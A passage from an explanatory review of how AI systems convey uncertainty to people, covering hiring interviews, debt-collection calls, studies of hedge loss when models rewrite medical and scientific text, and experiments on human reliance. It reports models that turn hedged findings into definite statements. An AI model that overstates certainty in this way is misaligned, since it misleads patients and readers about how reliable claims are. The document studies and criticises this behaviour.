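| Will the interviewer discriminate against me? | 3.30% reported gender discrimination with the AI and 5.98% with a human |

As far as the researchers describe, the firm told applicants only the first answer at the time, and nobody knew the others until the researchers had compared thousands of cases. Even the recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. An applicant who hung up on it probably gave up a slightly better chance of a job, though we can't tell from an average what would have happened to any one person. The result may not apply to other kinds of work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, notes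 that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study.

The fourth question is the most troubling for applicants. In the model Chicago Booth describes, a firm that quietly uses applicants' choice of interviewer as evidence hires more accurately, which hurts weaker applicants. They may think they are only choosing a more comfortable conversation, when the firm is also judging them by that choice. Knowing more about the AI's accuracy wouldn't help them, because what matters is how the employer uses their choice.

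People in legal disputes may have to deal with AI they did not choose to use. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 Germans about AI that gives legal advice or helps to settle conflicts. They point out that if one side uses AI to prepare its case, the other side has to respond to the result. Somebody who receives a letter prepared with AI can ask a lawyer whether the law it cites exists, but can't see what the other side told the software or left out. The survey used imagined scenarios, so it shows what people expect of legal AI, not how well they judge it when their own case depends on it.

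### Calls that no person makes

Some AI agents now start the conversation. In November 2025, Grabe and Lübke registered *Justification for AI Use*, a trial in which an AI voice agent would phone 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. The agent would handle the calls itself and transfer customers to a person only when necessary. Half of the 8,000 would hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI was calling, such as that it could offer an earlier appointment. The registration contains no results.

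A customer who believes this call is genuine can infer that someone at the company decided to have such calls made, but not that anyone looked at their file, chose them or approved the sentence they just heard. The promise of an earlier appointment might be true, but it is also what the company would say to keep them on the line. Grabe and Lübke plan to measure acceptance mainly by the number of appointments booked, which need not reflect trust.

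The person who answers the call may not be a customer. When the Chinese lender's AI reached a wrong number, it asked how the person was related to the borrower and, if the two knew each other, asked them to pass on a message. Someone who received such a call learned that the caller was looking for a person they knew, but couldn't tell from the call whether the debt or the lender was real. If borrowers said they owed nothing, the AI asked them to think back over their borrowing history and referred further questions to customer service.

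A human debt collector may be working from a bad file, just as an AI may, but can notice that the person's story sounds plausible and ask a colleague. Someone an AI has called by mistake can ring the lender on its published number to check that the call was genuine, but the lender's staff may be looking at the same mistaken record as the AI.

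## Does a system's uncertainty reach the people who read its output secondhand?

The lender's mistaken record may once have been marked as uncertain, for example with a note that a phone number was only a probable match. Neither the AI that dials the number nor the person who answers would see that note.

Medical messages can lose doubts in the same way. Suppose that software examines a patient's chest X-ray and drafts a comment, a second program puts the comment into plain language, and a doctor edits the result and sends it. The original comment contains a hedge, a word such as "may" or "likely" that shows the writer isn't certain. The table shows what happens to the hedge over five steps (the example and its figures are invented).

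| Step | If the doubt survives | If it vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model's internal probability | 60% pneumonia, 40% something else | 97% pneumonia, without good grounds |
| 2. The words it chooses | "The shadow is likely pneumonia" | "The shadow is pneumonia" |
| 3. Rewriting for the patient | "The shadow is likely to be a lung infection" | "Your X-ray shows a lung infection" |
| 4. The doctor's edit | "You probably have a lung infection" | "You have a lung infection" |
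| 5. The patient's reading | "It could still be something else" | "The doctor is sure" |

If a radiologist wrote the original comment, the radiologist performs the first two steps, and the rest stay the same. People seldom restore a hedge that was dropped early, because they would have to look at the X-ray again to know that it belonged there. Small losses also accumulate. If each of the last four steps preserves the doubt 80% of the time, and the losses are independent, the doubt reaches the patient only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time.

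### From a probability to a hedge

A model's internal probabilities are an imperfect guide to its errors, and more information is lost when the model puts its confidence into words. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four signals of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probability a model internally assigned to its answer was the best calibrated, followed in order by how often it repeated the answer when asked again, its hedges, and the percentage it gave when asked how confident it was. Someone who asks a chatbot how sure it is and gets a number is therefore probably getting the least well calibrated of the four signals.

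Researchers call a model's wording faithful if it sounds as certain as the model's internal confidence warrants. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this for 16 models. They asked a model the same question 20 more times and took the share of answers that agreed with a statement as the model's confidence in it. Another model rated from 0 to 1 how decisive the statement sounded. The score for an answer is

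*faithfulness* = 1 − mean of |*decisiveness* − *confidence*|

If 12 of the 20 repeated answers agree that the shadow is pneumonia, the confidence is 0.6. "The shadow is pneumonia" has a decisiveness of 1, which is 0.4 above the confidence, so it scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. "The shadow is likely pneumonia" might have a decisiveness of about 0.6 and score close to 1. The overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54.

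Simply asking the models to express uncertainty helped a little. The MetaFaith method gives a model longer instructions, which describe it as good at judging its own confidence and include examples of hedges. These instructions raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request 83% of the time. The paper calls the description crucial, but much of the gain seems to come from the examples. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request, 0.68 to 0.69 with instructions built around the examples, and 0.75 with both the examples and the description.

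*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which changes the model itself. The method samples ten answers to each training question, adds a hedge to each answer to match how well it agrees with the others, and trains the model on the results. One model's faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while its accuracy on the same questions fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%. Faithful answers can sound strange. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". Elsley was the model's best guess, but a patient who received such a sentence about an X-ray would hardly know how to act on it.

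The highest scores come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models attach a confidence score to every sentence and rewarded scores that matched the consistency of repeated answers. Good answers counted for more if the model had correctly predicted how faithful its scores would be ("metacognitive" means concerning one's own thinking). A second model turned the scores into hedges. Two small models, each with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.82 to 0.84 on a revised version of the faithfulness measure, while GPT-5 and two Gemini models, all with MetaFaith instructions, scored 0.61 to 0.70.

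The paper also criticises the two earlier methods. MetaFaith depends on how well a model follows instructions and can reduce the model's accuracy, and models trained with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning repeat the same hedges and sentence patterns.

None of these scores shows that an answer is right. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20 gets a perfect faithfulness score if it states that answer without hedging. One of the two small models scored 0.84 for faithfulness but answered only 41% of questions correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and answered 78% correctly. A reader deciding whether to believe a particular sentence needs the model to be both faithful and accurate. Eikema and colleagues also tested their method only on short factual questions, which are simpler than a clinic's reply containing several claims.

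A searcher who has learned from experience what "likely" means in a system's summaries about football may still misread it in summaries about medicine. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. It calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedge on one set and checked how well that average fitted new answers. For GPT-5, the average was off by 11 points on other questions from the same set and by 26 points on different sets. The averages for different hedges were also close together. The ranking of hedges by confidence seemed consistent from one set to the next, but for most models this was largely because confidence was higher in answers with no hedge at all.

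### What rewriting does to certainty

Even a perfectly chosen hedge has to survive the next program. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied what happens when a model rewords a text that is supposed to keep its meaning. They compared expressed certainty, which is how sure a text sounds, before and after:

*δ* = certainty of the new text − certainty of the original

Certainty distortion is the share of texts for which *δ* is not zero. It does not depend on whether the claim is true. In one example, a radiology report gives a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the reworded version says the disease is the cause.

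The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to judge which of the two texts expressed the main finding with more certainty, without telling it which was the original. They compared the texts directly because existing tools for scoring each text separately gave nearly everything a high score and missed small changes. The model's rating was on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle. The researchers repeated each comparison with the texts in the opposite order and counted contradictory ratings as ties.

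To check GPT-5.4 mini as a judge, the researchers gave 240 of the pairs to people, 129 of whom passed the quality checks. People agreed with one another only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. GPT-5.4 mini is therefore at least as good a judge as one person, though that is not a high standard.

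Five models reworded 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Each cell gives the percentage of texts whose certainty changed.

| | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified for patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38 | 44 | 26 | 13 | 30 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43 | 58 | 31 | 18 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 | 75 | 29 | 20 | 43 |
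| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60 | 75 | 24 | 27 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 69 | 38 | 26 | 49 |

Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, but GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often in the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it in the radiology ones. Hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than to lose it, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. Most models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain scientific findings and lowered that of only 20–50% of the most certain ones, although the two groups were the same size.

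The percentages include even slight changes that many readers would miss or dispute. The direction of the change is more reliable than its frequency, because a judge that made random mistakes would produce about as many false rises as false falls.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of its news rewrites, compared with 75% for the much smaller Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its nano version. Today's best models are newer than any of these. The cause of these changes is unclear. The researchers found no meaningful connection between whether a model agreed with a claim and whether it strengthened that claim. Models may instead have picked up the confident style of science journalism, or their training may have rewarded answers that sound decisive.

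When Claude Haiku repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of radiology sentences that sounded more certain than the original grew from 20% after one round to 40% after five. For scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round. Radiology reports contain about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific text, so there are more to remove in each round. A clinic might unintentionally repeat this process if one program summarises the record, another drafts the reply and a third shortens it.

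Telling the models to preserve certainty, along with two more general instructions about accuracy, reduced distortion from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly balanced. Readers' average trust might therefore be about right, but about four in ten sentences would still sound more or less certain than they should.

### Patient-friendly versions of medical notes

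In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models rewrite whole medical documents in plain language for patients. Their benchmark has 1,200 hospital notes, radiology reports and pathology reports, with 9,184 findings marked at five levels of certainty, from "no pneumonia" through "probable" and "possible" to findings that a doctor only plans to check.

The models left out more than half of the findings. Of those they kept, 34–39% retained their original level of certainty, and 43–45% lost the cue and became definite statements. Multiplying these by the share of findings that each model kept gives the outcome for every 100 findings in the original documents:

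- 33 to 48 appeared in the patient's version at all;
- 11 to 18 appeared with their original certainty;
- 15 to 21 appeared as definite statements.

Leaving out a finding can be a sensible way to simplify a note, but a patient can't tell whether the missing finding was trivial or a possible tumour. When instructed to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the models preserved the level of certainty in 43–48% of the findings they retained, but still made 34–40% definite. Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually recognise a hedge, choosing the right level of certainty 78% of the time when asked directly about a phrase, but it often did not preserve the hedge while rewriting.

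These losses are much larger than the 13–27% that Belem and colleagues found in radiology sentences simplified for patients. Du and colleagues chose documents with several levels of certainty, whereas Belem and colleagues selected only half of their sentences for containing a hedge. Du and colleagues also used rules to find the marked phrases, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. About 35% of the phrases are plain negations. Rewriting "no pneumonia" as "you do not have pneumonia" loses no uncertainty, so the benchmark overstates the problem if its scoring counted such rewordings as losses.

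Removing hedges raises readers' average trust and also makes it harder for them to tell reliable statements from unreliable ones. Suppose a clinic's replies contain 60 flat statements, 95% of them right, and 40 hedged ones, 60% of them right. A patient who interprets the hedges perfectly has 95% confidence in the flat statements and 60% in the hedged ones. If a rewriting program removes half of the hedges at random, the patient will have 95% confidence in those 20 statements too, although only about 60% of them are right.

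| | All hedges intact | Half the hedges gone |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that are right | 81% | 81% |
| Average confidence | 81% | 88% |
| Confidence in right statements | 85% | 90% |
| Confidence in wrong statements | 66% | 80% |
| Discernment | 19 points | 10 points |

A general warning could correct the average but would not bring back the lost discernment.

### When one program hands its answer to another

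Many systems consist of several programs that pass results along, and information about uncertainty can be lost between them even if no program rewords the result. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that must choose one of three search queries. In one case it gives the first query a 95% chance of being the best, and in another the chances are 36%, 34% and 30%. Both times it sends the first query, so the next program receives the same text and cannot distinguish a firm choice from a near tie.

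The paper calls the result confidence laundering, meaning that an uncertain decision is passed on in such a tidy form that the next program treats it as more certain than it is. In one example, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. Two people composed it, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If the first program passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, the next one receives a clear answer with no sign that there was a second composer.

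To test how much doubt survives, Shi and colleagues had a small model answer trivia questions with the help of a web search, 20 times each. They labelled a question uncertain if the answers varied widely. A second component then had to identify the uncertain questions from what the first one passed on. Its AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) depended on what it received:

| What the first model passed on | AUC |
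|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.62 |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.67 |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.79 |
| The answer and a signal from the model's internal state | 0.87 |

In a further comparison, adding an uncertainty signal made the downstream component less overconfident with every model tested. The paper's text gives neither the method nor the size of that reduction, so this is weaker evidence than the figures above. The main test used a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It measured whether software could detect the uncertainty, not whether anyone got a better answer.

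The internal signal preserved the most information, but it is useless to a patient or a doctor. It also requires access to the inside of the model, which companies that rent a model often don't have. A written description did nearly as well, and people can read it too. But because it is ordinary text, the next program may shorten it or leave it out.

### The person who presses send

There is little evidence about the fourth step. None of these experiments includes a person who edits an AI draft before sending it, so they can't show how often senders delete hedges. The nearest comparison is science reporting, where people pass on other people's findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people exaggerate about 30% of findings when they report them in different media.

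They also ran their own judge on news reports that people had written about the same scientific findings. The certainty differed from the original in 24% of these, compared with 44–75% of the models' news versions. The comparison is uneven because journalists may have had other information and a different purpose, while the models had only one sentence and an instruction. Still, it suggests that the models were not just copying human reporters' average habits.

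A doctor who deletes "likely" from a draft reply may have looked at the X-ray and become sure, in which case the patient receives better information than the draft contained. But if the doctor deleted it to save space, the reply hides a doubt that still exists. The edited sentence is the same in both cases, so a researcher with pairs of drafts and sent replies, like those from the 16-week study of clinicians, could count the missing hedges but would also have to find out why the doctors removed them.

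Senders can also do harm by passing on a draft unchanged. If the software has turned "likely pneumonia" into "pneumonia", a doctor who sends the draft unread signs a diagnosis that no person was certain of. Checking for false statements may not catch the error, since the patient may well have pneumonia. The doctor has to compare how certain the draft sounds with how strong the evidence is.

### How sure is "likely"?

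A hedge that gets through the first four steps still means different things to different readers. Terranova and colleagues showed AI-written answers with various hedges to native speakers of seven languages. For each answer, participants gave a lower and an upper limit for the AI's apparent confidence that it was correct. The limits were 23 percentage points apart on average for English speakers and 29 for Hindi speakers.

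Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than most others for the least certain phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures for the most certain ones. The researchers take this to confirm cultural and linguistic differences. But a model had written the answers in each language, so the Italian phrases may have been stronger than the Japanese ones. Only seven to ten people per language passed the checks, too few to represent a country's readers.

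Wide ranges are a problem even within one language. Eikema and colleagues trained their models using a table that matches hedges to probabilities, based on research into how people understand such words. "Possible" stands for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70%, "quite likely" for 70–80% and "very likely" for 80–90%. These bands are 10 to 15 points wide, much narrower than the 23 points that English speakers typically allowed for a single phrase. A patient might see no difference between "quite likely" and "very likely", even if a model followed the table exactly.

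## Do people use displayed uncertainty well?

Even a hedge that survives every rewording helps only if the reader responds to it sensibly. Ideally, the reader trusts the doubtful statement less and the others as much as before. A reader might instead start to doubt the whole page, which is a level shift, or skim past the hedge and get no benefit from it.

### Highlights, links and other people's opinions

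Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several kinds of signal on 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. Each participant saw nine search queries with answers taken from Google's AI search summaries. Five queries were about policy debates such as gun control, and four were about subjects such as inflation and vaccines. One group learned that AI had written the answers. Another saw the same words laid out as an ordinary search result, with a statement that AI had not written them. The other four groups knew that AI had written the answers, and each saw a different addition to the page: reference links, coloured highlighting, an explanation of how Google's AI search works, or the percentage of users who had found such information helpful.

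Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table shows the change in each rating compared with the plain AI page.

| | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text shown as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
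| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Confidence highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of the AI | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Other users' opinions, good and bad combined | +0.02 | +0.02 |

These effects are small. The 0.04-point gain for ordinary search may be due to chance, since 27% of random reshuffles of the groups produced a difference at least that large. The evidence for the gain in willingness to share is stronger.

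Links raised trust whether or not they were valid. On some pages the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, and trust in those pages was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could be chance. Because they changed only one link per page, this doesn't show that people would accept a page of invented sources. Still, few people seem to have noticed the bad links. Even on the first page, where participants spent the most time, a bad link did not lower trust.

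One page had a worse error, which came from Google's AI and not from the researchers. When asked how governments fight inflation, the AI suggested higher public spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Adding links raised trust in this answer too.

In the highlighting group, some pages had only orange marks and others had both orange and green. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. Li and Aral report that trust fell on both kinds of page, and conclude that revealing an AI's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. Their averages support this much better for low confidence than for high. Pages with only orange marks scored 0.34 points below pages with both colours. If half the pages had only orange marks,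 the two-colour pages differed from a plain AI page by about

−0.157 + 0.5 × 0.338 ≈ +0.01 points

and if a third did, by about −0.04. Either way, most of the fall came from pages with only orange marks. No page had only green ones, so the experiment can't show what a sign of high confidence does by itself.

Some loss of trust was probably right, since the researchers marked claims in orange when they conflicted with other sources online, and careful readers should have trusted those claims less. But participants rated their trust in whole answers, and the experiment didn't measure the accuracy of their beliefs. It therefore shows that overall trust changed, but can't show whether people doubted the orange sentences in particular or took the colour as a reason to doubt everything.

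People in the highlighting group also spent about five seconds less on each page than those who saw the plain AI version, while people who saw links spent about six seconds more. The highlighted pages had no links, so readers could not click through to check an orange claim.

Other users' opinions affected trust more than the links did. Trust was 0.21 points higher when 65–95% of users had supposedly found the information helpful than when 5–35% had. The researchers had picked these percentages at random. Participants couldn't have known that, but the result shows that a number beside a text can change trust in it even when the number carries no information about the text.

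### Do hedges help people tell right from wrong?

The wording of an answer can change reliance far more than a coloured mark. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer after different opening phrases. Nobody relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 92% relied on those that began "I'm entirely sure it's" and 68% on those that began "I would answer it's". Similar phrases could differ a lot, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. The effect of wording on reliance helps people only if the more confident phrases accompany answers that are more likely to be correct.

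A 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues compared confident AI answers with answers that began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The hedge lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. Later papers differ on whether it also made people more accurate. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write that it did. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, write that it reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that trust fell in the experiment and accuracy did not improve.

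A hedge can make people's judgments more accurate without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose people accept 80% of an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and a hedge on every answer cuts this to 60%. If 70% of the answers are wrong, the share that people judge correctly rises from 38% to 46%, but only because they reject more answers of both kinds. If half are wrong, the share stays at 50%. If most are right, as with today's search summaries, it falls.

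Wu and colleagues found that an AI persuaded people less when it hedged, which is a drawback when the AI is right. They asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and opinions from 0% to 100%, then showed them an AI response and let them revise their ratings. The responses varied in detail and were hedged, neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly") in tone. Hedged responses moved people towards the AI's position by 10.6 points on average, emphatic ones by 13.2 and neutral ones by 15.6. More detailed responses moved people further. People also moved away from the AI's position more often after hedged responses (23% of cases) than after neutral ones (18%).

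The AI was always right on the factual claims, though participants didn't know this. Its answers raised their accuracy from 63% to 80%, so any hedge that weakened its influence made them less accurate. The experiment can't measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the AI gave no wrong factual answers. It does suggest that writers gain little from an emphatic tone, since plain statements persuaded people more than emphatic ones.

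*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* provides the clearest test of whether hedges help. In the study, 210 people in the United Kingdom read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. The person could not see the AI's pieces, so an instruction such as "the pink one" might fit several. Participants judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and said whether they would accept the move. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Different groups of participants saw the same moves with different information.

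| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| The description, with hedges on known errors | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| The description, with hedges chosen by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

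With the usual message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A description helped because they could compare it with the instruction. When the researchers also added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, people did about as well as those who could see the board.

No real system can hedge only its mistakes, so the researchers also placed hedges according to the model's stated uncertainty. These hedges did not improve discernment, which was lower than with the description alone, though that difference could be chance. The hedges sounded just as uncertain to readers, but only about 69% of them fell on wrong moves, hardly better than random placement, since 64% of all moves were wrong. When a hedge fell on a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

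Participants therefore responded sensibly to what they read, but the hedges carried almost no information, and participants had no way to discover this. The puzzle was unusually hard for the model. Its uncertainty predicts its errors better on ordinary factual questions, so the hedges in a search summary might fall somewhere between the two versions tested here.

### Percentages and the way people read them

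A percentage is less vague than "likely", but people don't always act on it as intended. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people a computer's forecasts of rain or of whether a borrower would repay a loan. After each rain forecast, participants said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity that day. In the loan task, they said how likely they would be to approve the loan, before and after seeing the forecast. They then learned what had happened.

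Some participants saw the model's raw probabilities, and others saw probabilities that the researchers had calibrated. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts. One likely reason is that the raw forecasts were already fairly good. The rain model's expected calibration error was 0.09 before calibration and 0.01 after, and most people would struggle to notice that improvement over 20 forecasts.

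The researchers then added a correction for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, an account of decision-making by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A stated probability *p* feels like

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ sets the strength of the distortion. With γ at 0.71, the value that the researchers took from earlier work on Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. The corrected system therefore displays about 90% when it wants the reader to act as if the chance were 80%.

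With this correction, decisions followed the forecasts more closely than in any other version. People's stated trust in the model did not change, which again suggests that trust and reliance can change independently. The result is only indirect evidence of better discernment, because it measures agreement with the forecasts, not decision quality. But the forecasts were informative, so following them more closely should usually help people distinguish wet days from dry ones.

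After the correction, the displayed probability is no longer calibrated. A 90% that really means 80% will mislead a reader who takes it literally, compares it with another forecast or passes it on to a friend. Nizri and colleagues cite earlier work by Vodrahalli and others in which people's final answers improved when an AI appeared more confident than it was. Overstating confidence can help people who use good advice too little, as the participants who guessed ages from photographs did. But a company could make the same adjustment to sell more, and readers would see no difference.

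Understanding displayed uncertainty also doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed an AI's confident recommendations more often than its uncertain ones, but made no better decisions because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A patient can correctly understand that a diagnosis is 60% likely and still not know what to do.

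### Giving readers something to check

Unlike a hedge, a source helps only if the reader opens it. Irons and colleagues showed 162 Americans answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% were wrong. Participants could consult the full article, three passages that a search program had picked from it, or an AI-written explanation of the answer. To make sure that the results came from people who used this material, the researchers excluded work from those who had barely done so.

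| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but this hides a large difference in discernment. The last two rows follow from the others. If 30% of the answers are wrong, and *H* and *F* are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept, then

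*accepted* = 0.7 × *H* + 0.3 × *F*

*correct* = 0.7 × *H* + 0.3 × (1 − *F*)

Solving these for each group gives a difference between *H* and *F* of about 65 points with the full article, 65 with the passages and 39 with the explanations. The passages therefore saved time without reducing people's discernment, while the explanations led people to accept most of the errors. Overall accuracy barely reflected this because most answers were right, and people who accept nearly everything judge those correctly.

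The experiment put explanations at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. Participants believed a different AI was checking whether the answer was correct, and an explanation from a model that actually checked would presumably work better. But AI-written answers often come with reasons produced by the same system, and readers can't tell whether the system checked the answer or only justified it.

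Passages were less helpful for answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as what its main finding was. People did best on these answers with the full text, although its advantage over the passages could be due to chance. Medical summaries also usually combine material from several places.

In the search experiment, a link raised trust even when nobody could have verified anything by clicking it. Here, people saw the relevant text within a click or two and had the job of judging it. A search page could put the supporting sentence directly under each claim, so readers wouldn't have to open a page and look for it.

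### Warnings that never change, and silence

A standing disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", accompanies every answer, so readers can't use it to identify which answers are wrong. In the search experiment, the closest equivalent was an explanation of Google's AI that listed its strengths and weaknesses, including misinterpreting sources. The explanation had no overall effect on trust, though people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers *more* after reading it.

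A more specific warning also did little to help members of the public in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. In the experiment, 418 British adults judged an AI's predictions about whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the model. Beforehand, some participants saw no example predictions, some saw confident or unconfident examples, and one group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

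Compared with seeing no examples, only this last disclosure affected how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance, and only on some measures of performance. The experiment compared people's average ratings with overall measures such as accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether the warning helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Calibration also did not improve as participants worked through 15 cases. They were not told the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, people who got feedback on 50 AI answers improved greatly, but most patients who see such a score get no feedback like this. The participants who worked through the 15 cases gave nearly the same ratings for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so asking about these separately may add little.

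A system can also abstain, meaning that it gives no answer when it is unsure, so readers don't have to interpret its uncertainty. Suppose that 80 of a system's 100 answers are right, and that it withholds the 20 it is least sure of, half of which are wrong (invented figures). Of the 80 answers left, 70 are right, so even a reader who ignores every hedge sees an error in one answer in eight instead of one in five. However, the system also withholds ten right answers.

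The absence of an answer can be hard to interpret, though. In late 2024, Li and Aral ran 11,372 search queries in each of seven countries and found that Google showed an AI summary for 51% of health queries but only 1% of those that mentioned Covid. A searcher who gets no summary can't tell whether the system had low confidence, the company was avoiding the subject, or that kind of query rarely gets one.

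Asking a question is sometimes better than answering or abstaining, but models rarely asked in the puzzle experiments. With images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. A model writing a search summary usually has no chance to ask, and in a clinic the question would go to the doctor.

The forms also differ in how much work they leave to the reader and in what happens when somebody copies the text into an email.

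| | Can it single out a doubtful claim? | What the reader must do | After copying as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | No | Find the errors unaided | Usually left behind |
| Verbal hedge | Yes, if well placed | Decide what "likely" means | Stays unless someone edits it |
| Percentage | Yes, if informative | Turn a number into a decision | Stays unless someone edits it |
| Highlighting | Yes, if well placed | Learn what the colours mean | Disappears |
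| Source | Only once the reader opens it | Read it and compare | The address may survive |
| Abstention | Yes, by leaving the claim out | Look elsewhere | Nothing to copy |

For recipients, a hedge written into the sentence has an advantage over a coloured mark, because the sender may paste only the words and lose the mark. But the last two rows suggest that letting readers check a claim, or leaving it out, avoids relying on how they interpret "likely".

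### Training text for the person who reads it

Most methods for expressing uncertainty aim to match a model's words to its internal confidence. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Suppose a doctor reads AI-written case notes and estimates each patient's chance of having a certain condition. If the model is linguistically calibrated, about 40% of the patients given a 40% chance by the doctor will have the condition.

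This turns a vague question about the tone of a paragraph into one that a researcher can score. Let *z* be the text, *x* a question about its subject and *y* the correct answer. A reader of *z* spreads their belief over the possible answers, and *f*(*x*, *z*)ᵧ is the probability they put on the correct one. The model's reward is the logarithm of that probability:

*reward* = log *f*(*x*, *z*)ᵧ

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. The reader's average score is highest when their forecast matches the true probabilities, so the model does best by informing the reader honestly. It also scores very poorly when it makes the reader certain of something false.

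Suppose a patient could have any of four conditions, and the evidence supports a 60% probability of condition A and a 40% probability of condition B. The table uses invented forecasts and natural logarithms.

| The note | The reader's forecast | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| States that it is A | 97% A, 1% each of the others | −1.86 |
| Declines to give a diagnosis | 25% each | −1.39 |
| Gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance | 60% A, 40% B | −0.67 |

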